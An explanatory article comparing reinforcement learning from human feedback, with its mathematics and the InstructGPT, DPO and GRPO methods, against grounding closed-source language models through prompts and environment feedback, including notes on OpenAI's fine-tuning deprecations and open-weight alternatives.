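# Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with steering closed-source language models through prompts and environment feedback

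## What does each approach change, and who is able to change it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to the text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task one action at a time. There are two broad ways to get a model to behave as people want. Its developer can change the model itself, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and a training procedure makes the preferred kind more likely. Or someone can leave the model unchanged and change its input, such as the instructions, a few worked examples, or reports of how its last action turned out. Most users of the strongest models can only change the input, because the companies that own those models keep them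 private.

### Parameters and context

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let $x$ be the context, meaning all the text that goes into the model before its next output. Let $y$ be that output, a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. And let $\theta$ be the parameters, or weights, the numbers inside the model. The model then defines a probability for every possible output:

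$$p(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Software produces an answer by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities and adding each to the text until the answer is complete. Settings such as temperature make the draw more or less random, but the probabilities themselves depend only on $\theta$ and $x$.

The developer sets the model's parameters in stages. During pretraining, the developer adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Everything the developer does to the parameters after that is post-training, which includes RLHF, usually alongside training on example answers and on tasks that a program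 can score. The parameters stay fixed once the model is deployed.

The context, by contrast, changes with every message. A company that builds a product on a model normally puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of the context. The user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents or tool results come after it. Material in the context can change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing $\theta$, an effect researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will probably supply the French. The effect disappears when the examples are removed from the context.

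A change to $\theta$ affects every later conversation with that copy of the model, while a change to $x$ affects only one. The user has to supply the change to $x$ again next time and, on most commercial interfaces, pay for its tokens again. A change to $x$ is also far easier to undo, because a user can delete a bad instruction in seconds, while reversing a bad training run means going back to a saved copy of the old parameters.

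### Where the feedback comes from and where it acts

RLHF and prompting with environment feedback differ in where the feedback comes from and where it takes effect, and comparisons tend to merge these two differences. The feedback may come from people's preferences or from the results of actions in an environment. Feedback from either source can take effect in either place.

| Source of feedback | Takes effect in the parameters | Takes effect in the context |
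|---|---|---|
| Human preference | RLHF: people compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer | A user replies that a draft is too formal, and the model rewrites it |
| Environment | An agent gets a reward when it completes a task in a simulated world, and training updates the model | A coding agent receives the error message from a failed test and tries again |

RLHF and a coding agent that receives its own error messages differ in both the kind of feedback they use and where it goes. RLHF uses human preferences to update the model's weights, while the agent puts error messages in the model's context. If the agent outperforms an RLHF-trained model that works without error messages, the advantage may come from the messages themselves or from putting feedback in the context. An experiment that varies only one of these factors can separate their effects.

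Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, used environment feedback to change a model's parameters, which is neither RLHF nor prompting. A 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 model controlled an agent in BabyAI-Text, a small simulated world that the agent perceives only through written descriptions. At each step, the model receives a prompt with the goal, a description of what is in view, and the available commands (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle).

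The researchers scored each command by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, rather than letting the model write freely. If the model gave 0.5 to "turn" and then 0.4 to "left", "turn left" would score 0.2. They rescaled the scores to sum to one and used them as probabilities to draw a command. The simulated world then returned a new description and, on the rare occasions when the agent had earned one, a reward. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) used the rewards to update the parameters.

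Most RLHF work up to then had used PPO too, which makes the contrast a clean one. In RLHF, as Carta and colleagues point out, the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons to give any answer a score. In BabyAI-Text it comes from the environment. The other difference is that in RLHF nothing outside the model responds to what it does. Each token counts as an action and the text so far counts as the state, so the next state is just the old text with one more token on the end:

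$$\text{RLHF: } s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{environment: } s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action and $\mathcal{T}$ is the rule by which the environment changes. The model does not have this rule and can learn it only from the results of the agent's actions. Ordinary RLHF can teach a model which answers people like, so it can teach that a particular door was locked only if the person judging the answer knew that.

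The BabyAI-Text work aimed for functional grounding, which means getting a model's internal handling of symbols to fit an outside process well enough to predict and control it. This grounding is defined relative to a particular environment, so a model grounded in one simulated world need not be grounded in a warehouse. The work suggests that pretraining leaves a gap in grounding because predicting the next word gives no direct incentive to solve problems in an environment, and a model that only predicts text cannot intervene to find out what causes what.

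Grounding differs from alignment with people's preferences, though Carta and colleagues also use "alignment" for the fit between a model's knowledge and its environment. A recipe can appeal to everyone who reads it and still produce a burnt dish in an oven that runs hot. An agent that has mastered an airline's booking site can reliably find the cheapest flight, but that flight may leave at four in the morning when the traveller would have paid more for a better time. In practice the two overlap. Whoever decides what the environment rewards is expressing a preference. Human raters also often know things about the world, and some of that knowledge affects their comparisons.

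### What "closed-source" allows

The label "closed-source" is slightly misleading, because this comparison depends on access to the weights, not the source code. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained weights, and open-source if the training data and code are also available. Both differ from models such as Claude and GPT, which outsiders can reach only through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the owner's servers. Closed models vary considerably in how much control they allow.

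Someone with only a chat window controls their own messages and perhaps a few saved preferences, while the provider writes the system prompt and chooses the model. A developer on the API can also write the system prompt, insert worked examples, choose a particular dated version of the model, and connect tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and its result is added to the context. Prompting with environment feedback needs only this access, none of which changes $\theta$. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of output tokens, so a developer can measure how much a new instruction changed them instead of estimating the effect from a few samples. Carta and colleagues' method of scoring commands depends on such probabilities.

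In provider-run fine-tuning, the customer supplies data and the provider trains a copy of the model on it, which changes the copy's weights. The customer can use that copy through the API but never receives the weights. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the version closest to RLHF. The customer uploads a set of prompts and a grader, which gives each answer a numerical score. OpenAI's platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be as simple as a check that the answer matches a reference, or it can be another language model with a written marking scheme. In the guide's worked example, about a company's security policy, half of the score comes from each. A few dozen good examples can be enough to start.

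The guide also warns that the method suits only some tasks. Qualified experts should agree on the right answer, that answer should be hard to guess, and the model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there are no good answers to reinforce. OpenAI lists style among the things a customer can tune this way, but Microsoft (2026), which was offering the same method on the same OpenAI model through its own cloud in April 2026, says it is not a fit for style or tone. Microsoft recommends prompts or training on written examples instead, and tells customers to get the best results they can from the system prompt before training.

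The last step is full access to the parameters, which only the owner has in the case of a closed model. Anyone with the weights can train them on any reward, human or otherwise, save every intermediate copy, and inspect the model's internal computations as it runs.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI is withdrawing provider-run fine-tuning from ordinary customers in stages, which are listed on its *Deprecations* page. From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start. From July 2, neither could organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers were to lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027, but OpenAI has since moved that date up to December 15, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a trade site's checklist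 that quotes the company's notice. The announcement concerns self-serve fine-tuning, so private arrangements with large clients may well continue.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on the same day. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions follow on January 14, 2027. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that fine-tuned versions will shut down on the same schedule, and concludes that customers will have no OpenAI model left on which to retrain.

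Before OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4.1 mini, a customer with a fine-tuned version asked whether they had "wasted money and compute" in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Another user expected at least six months' notice, the minimum that OpenAI's policy promises for generally available models. OpenAI gave notice for GPT-4.1 mini on October 14, three months before the shutdown. A customer in this position keeps the training data and the grader but loses the parameters, because OpenAI never handed them over. However, OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown date.

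Microsoft has been slower to end access to fine-tuning. In February 2026, it announced on its Foundry blog that current customers could continue fine-tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini on the platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

A customer who relies on prompts loses less when a model is retired, because the same prompt will run on the replacement. But the replacement has a different $\theta$, so the same $x$ can produce different behaviour. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as the successor to the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It costs less per token than any of them, but by default it generates reasoning before it answers. Digital Matters warns that this can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older website plugins that depend on the model calling functions in a set way.

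Sometimes a provider changes a model's parameters but keeps the same API name. The November 24 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports an update to "chat-latest", a name that always points to the newest ChatGPT model, and recommends other models for production use. ChatGPT users have even less control over which model they use. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14 but kept it available to developers through the API.

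OpenAI set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and davinci-002, the last base models on its API. That leaves its customers with only models that have already been through post-training, as is the case with the other well-known closed assistants. A user who writes a system prompt for one of these models is therefore choosing $x$ for parameters that human feedback has already shaped. If the instruction "answer in two sentences and admit when you are unsure" works, it does so partly because training taught the model to follow instructions at all. Testing what prompting can do without that training requires a base model, which in practice now means an open-weight one.

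### The open-weight alternative

Open-weight models let outsiders change $\theta$ again, though doing so still takes considerable work. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) recalls that post-training used to mean hiring an infrastructure team, finding chips, setting up software libraries and debugging failed runs. The company's product, Tinker, handles the infrastructure, while the customer supplies the data, training code and rewards. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar service for Qwen, GLM and Kimi, three Chinese families of open-weight models, with training on examples or by reinforcement learning. Together AI says customers own the resulting model, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning customers did not own theirs. Both companies are describing their own products, so their claims about ease and price deserve some caution.

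This freedom means starting from a somewhat weaker model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

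These figures depend on when the gap is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Of three earlier releases that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

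Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models towards them. If so, the private figure is a better guide to how a model will do on a company's own unpublished work. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag even longer.

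All these figures compare models as their makers released them. Someone who retrains an open-weight model for a single job cares about how well it does that job after training, which a general index does not measure.

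## How does RLHF turn human preferences into new parameters?

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's base model GPT-3 that follows instructions, became the template for RLHF on language models. Researchers had already tried the method on narrower tasks such as summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the full range of customer requests. The training had three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Then contractors ranked the model's answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

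### Demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote most of the roughly 13,000 prompts used in the demonstration step because GPT-3's customers did not often phrase their requests as instructions. For each prompt, a contractor wrote a good answer, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to give high probability to each token of that answer. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same calculation as pretraining, but the text shows an assistant responding to prompts.

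The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026) gives an example of what post-training as a whole changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with Florida's governor, an executive order and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

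Training on demonstrations has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good written answers are expensive and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. Comparing answers is easier, since most people can tell which of two condolence letters is better even if they would struggle to write either. Comparisons also carry negative information, because they mark one of two whole answers as worse, while supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one particular text, token by token.

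### Turning rankings into a score

For the comparison step, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking counts as a comparison, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts.

To get from pairs to scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is also used to rate competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

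$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

The reward model has to estimate these scores. Ouyang and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They then adjusted its parameters $\phi$ to minimise this loss, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the one they ranked lower:

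$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training therefore raises the score of the answer the contractor chose relative to the other, and adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

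Only the differences between scores are meaningful, as Liu and colleagues note, because adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The reward model predicted the choices of contractors in its training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a better reward model could not have predicted their choices much more accurately.

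### The objective and its optimum

The reinforcement learning step needed no new human labels. It used about 31,000 prompts from customers, and the reward model scored whatever the language model wrote in reply. The aim was to find parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x;\theta)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x;\theta)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

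The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the copy saved after the demonstration step. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it trained on, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards strange answers that score well but that people dislike. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

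This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two terms combine:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, $Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and call the result $p^*(y)$. The objective becomes

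$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best choice is $p = p^*$:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In other words, ideal RLHF takes the probabilities the model already had and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

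| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, B is still more likely than C, although C has the higher reward. The reference model made B three times as likely as C, and a one-point lead in reward multiplies C's probability relative to B's by only $e$, about 2.7. At β = 0.5, the same lead multiplies it by $e^2$, about 7.4, so C becomes much more likely than B. The average reward is 0.5 under the reference model, 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence from the reference rises from zero to 0.30 and 1.06. All the probability moves to C as β approaches zero, and the model returns to the reference as β grows.

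Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which means that at the exact optimum, a one-point lead in reward would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. This factor is less extreme than it looks, because any particular hundred-token answer starts with a minute probability. But a finite training run may well stop far short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

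### What a PPO update does

The formula can't be applied directly to a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, so training has to approach the optimum by trial and error. InstructGPT used PPO, the same algorithm as the BabyAI-Text experiments, but the reward came from the reward model instead of a simulated world.

The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, 512 at a time in this case, and the reward model scores each finished answer. A further network, the value model or critic, estimates from any partial answer what the final score will be. The difference between what happened and what the critic expected is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, which PPO computes for each token. If the critic expected 1.2 and the answer earned 2, the tokens in it will tend to have positive advantages. PPO then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of tokens with positive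 advantages and lower the probability of the others, by maximising the average of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\theta)}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. InstructGPT set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so if a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising it to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that the updates would be far too large without such a limit. After the update, the model writes a new batch of answers and the process repeats. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers in all, about eight for each prompt.

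Clipping discourages large changes within one update, but many small changes in the same direction could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving too far in total from the reference model, and InstructGPT's training applied it at every token.

Neither was enough to preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. After PPO, the model did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team therefore mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, using eight times as many pretraining examples as model-written answers, and rewarded the model for predicting that text well. This removed most of the losses, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading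 scores.

For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the demonstration and PPO runs together used less than 2% of the computation needed to pretrain GPT-3. Contractors preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 by a wide margin, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is awkward to run, since it involves several models at once and constant sampling of new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons directly, by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

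$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The trouble is again $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the trained model in place of $p^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

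$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x;\theta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x;\theta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.2 each, and training raises the preferred one to 0.3 and lowers the other to 0.1. At β = 1, the model now implies a 75% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.29. Pairs that the model orders wrongly produce the largest updates, while pairs that it already separates by a wide margin hardly change the model. Training doesn't need a separate reward model, a critic or newly generated answers.

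In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries, short dialogues and control of sentiment. Later comparisons are less favourable to DPO. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) cites a test on a dialogue dataset in which GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset and one AI judge, but the tutorial also gives a theoretical reason to expect a gap.

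RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but DPO can go wrong where the comparisons cover few of the answers a model might give. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. RLHF moves all the probability to the first answer. It cannot move any to the third, because the formula for the optimum multiplies the reference probability, which is zero. DPO's loss is just as low if most of the probability goes to the third answer, as long as the second gets none, because no comparison includes the third. PPO is less exposed to this problem because the reward model scores whatever the model actually writes, although those scores may also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons on the model's current answers to narrow the gap.

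### Comparison inside a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps reinforcement learning and the reward but drops the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, and each one gets a score $r_j$. The advantage of a rollout is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

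$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipping and a KL penalty as before. If one of four attempts at a programming task passes the tests and scores 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed attempt gets about −0.58. If all four fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

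GRPO mainly saves memory, because it removes the critic. The critic is typically as large as the model in training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's own use of GRPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also identifies the critic as the bottleneck that GRPO removes. InstructGPT would have saved little memory this way, because even its 175-billion-parameter model had a critic of only 6 billion parameters. GRPO also assigns credit less precisely than PPO, because it gives a wasted paragraph in a successful rollout the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

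### Feedback from AI judges and programs

In all of these algorithms, the score can come from a model instead of a person. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human comparisons with a model's own. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a set of written principles and revises it, and the developers use the revisions for supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the better one in each pair, and the developers use those choices to train a reward model or to train the language model directly.

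AI judges are much cheaper than contractors. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains GPT-4's judgements of four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summaries and dialogue, but warn that training passes on the judge's biases and overconfidence. Many developers keep some human labels as a check. People still shape the outcome by writing the principles and choosing the judge, which has usually been post-trained on human preferences itself.

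Verifiable rewards remove judgement from the scoring, because a program checks whether the code passes its tests or the final number is right. In a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for one that did not fully match and −2 for one the program could not read, and added or subtracted a point for format. Such rewards leave much less room for noise, but they do not measure anything the program does not check. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, only on such rewards, and it mixed languages in its answers. Zeng and colleagues explain that DeepSeek fixed this by adding demonstrations and preference training in later stages.

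Lambert describes a similar split between training methods across the field today. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of a conversation, preference training such as RLHF or DPO shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and verifiable rewards improve performance on problems with checkable answers. In early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, people often treated RLHF and post-training as nearly the same thing. This is no longer the case, but Lambert argues that developers still need RLHF to get the best results.

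### Whose preferences the data record

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group of people, not "human values". Among the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and American, at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI had selected contractors partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its researchers. Most of the prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist, which had started with its own employees.

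The researchers' instructions also shaped the preferences. During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed this order for the final evaluation. A contractor following the instructions could therefore rank the same two answers one way in training and the opposite way in the evaluation. The researchers also suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much on simple questions because the instructions encouraged contractors to reward humility.

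A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original 40 did. This suggests that the preference was not peculiar to those 40 people, but it is weaker evidence about the wider population, because both groups came from the same two hiring companies.

Pooling everyone's choices into one score also means that optimisation can nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model finds both equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. By the formula for the optimum, the trained model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the split in opinion. At β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, even though the reward model has recorded the split accurately.

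Sometimes no single score can represent the group's preferences. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three people who each have consistent preferences. One ranks the answers C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single score would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if all three people were indifferent.

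Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by predicting the winner of each pair without assigning scores, then looking for a model whose answers win at least half the time against any rival's. In one summarisation experiment it beat standard RLHF in about 60% of comparisons, but it is harder to train. Other researchers fit separate rewards for different people or groups, but the developer then has to decide whose reward to use when a model answers someone new.

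Even with a single person, a comparison doesn't record how much the choice mattered. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often an answer wins. If everyone slightly prefers the version without a spelling mistake, that version gets a large lead in reward. But if 60% of people reject an answer because they find it insulting and the rest slightly prefer it, the other answer leads by only 0.41. InstructGPT's contractors also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as invented facts, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings, and the researchers dropped ties.

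A preference label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models, includes a question about who is president of South Africa. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. The label is the same whichever of these qualities the participant cared about, so a reward model trained on it could learn to reward any of them.

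## How do prompts and environment feedback ground a closed-source model?

A user can ground a closed-source model by describing an environment in the prompt and adding the result of each action to the context. The model then chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. Researchers developed the basic methods in 2022 and 2023, mostly with household robots and games, and some agents built in 2026 still use them.

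### Open and closed loops

An agent starts with a goal $g$ and a first observation $o_1$, such as a list of what is in the room. In an open loop, the model writes a whole plan at the start, and software carries it out whatever happens. In a closed loop, the result of each action goes back to the model before it chooses the next one. By step $t$, the model has a record of everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

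Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, also separate closed loops by how much the model may change. In an implicit closed loop, it keeps its original plan $P_0$ and changes only the next action. In an explicit closed loop, it rewrites the rest of the plan:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{open loop:} \quad & P_0 \sim p(\cdot \mid g, o_1; \theta) \\
\text{implicit closed loop:} \quad & a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid g, c_t, P_0; \theta) \\
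\text{explicit closed loop:} \quad & P_t \sim p(\cdot \mid g, c_t, P_{t-1}; \theta)
\end{aligned}$$

An agent plans to take a mug from the cupboard, wash it in the kitchen sink and put it on the kitchen table, but the sink is blocked. If it changes only its next action, it might go to the bathroom sink instead, then return to a plan that assumes the agent is still in the kitchen. If it rewrites the plan, it can add the walk back.

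AdaPlanner rewrites the plan only when something unexpected happens. The model writes its plan as a Python program, with a check after each subgoal, such as whether the agent is holding the lettuce. If a check fails, the program reports where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three actions with their results. The model then outputs a new plan and the step to resume from, so the agent does not have to start again.

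Sun and colleagues tested AdaPlanner on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about chores in a simulated house. It completed 92% of them with one version of GPT-3 and 81% with GPT-3.5. When the GPT-3.5 version wrote its plans in English instead of code, its success rate fell to 46%. The researchers attribute the difference to code leaving the model less room to invent things.

### What a grounding prompt contains

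A prompt for this kind of work usually lists the available actions and the rules for using them, gives a few worked episodes, and then states the goal and what has happened so far. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a short explanation of the task and eight permitted actions, such as navigating to an object, picking it up or slicing it. The prompt then gave some worked examples, followed by the current goal, the subgoals already completed and every object the agent had seen. It ended with "Next plan:", which the model completed.

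The software chose the worked examples automatically by finding the instructions in a small training set that were most similar to the current one. For the task of cooking a potato, an example about cooking an egg is more useful than one about cleaning a plate. The software prompted the model for a new plan whenever a subgoal failed or took too long. If the agent had failed to find a potato but had passed a fridge, the new prompt included the word "fridge", and the model could suggest looking inside it.

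In LLM-Planner, Song and colleagues also used logit biases, an API setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, to favour permitted actions and objects the agent had already seen. This changes the output without changing the parameters or the context, so it is a small exception to the division between methods that change parameters and methods that change context.

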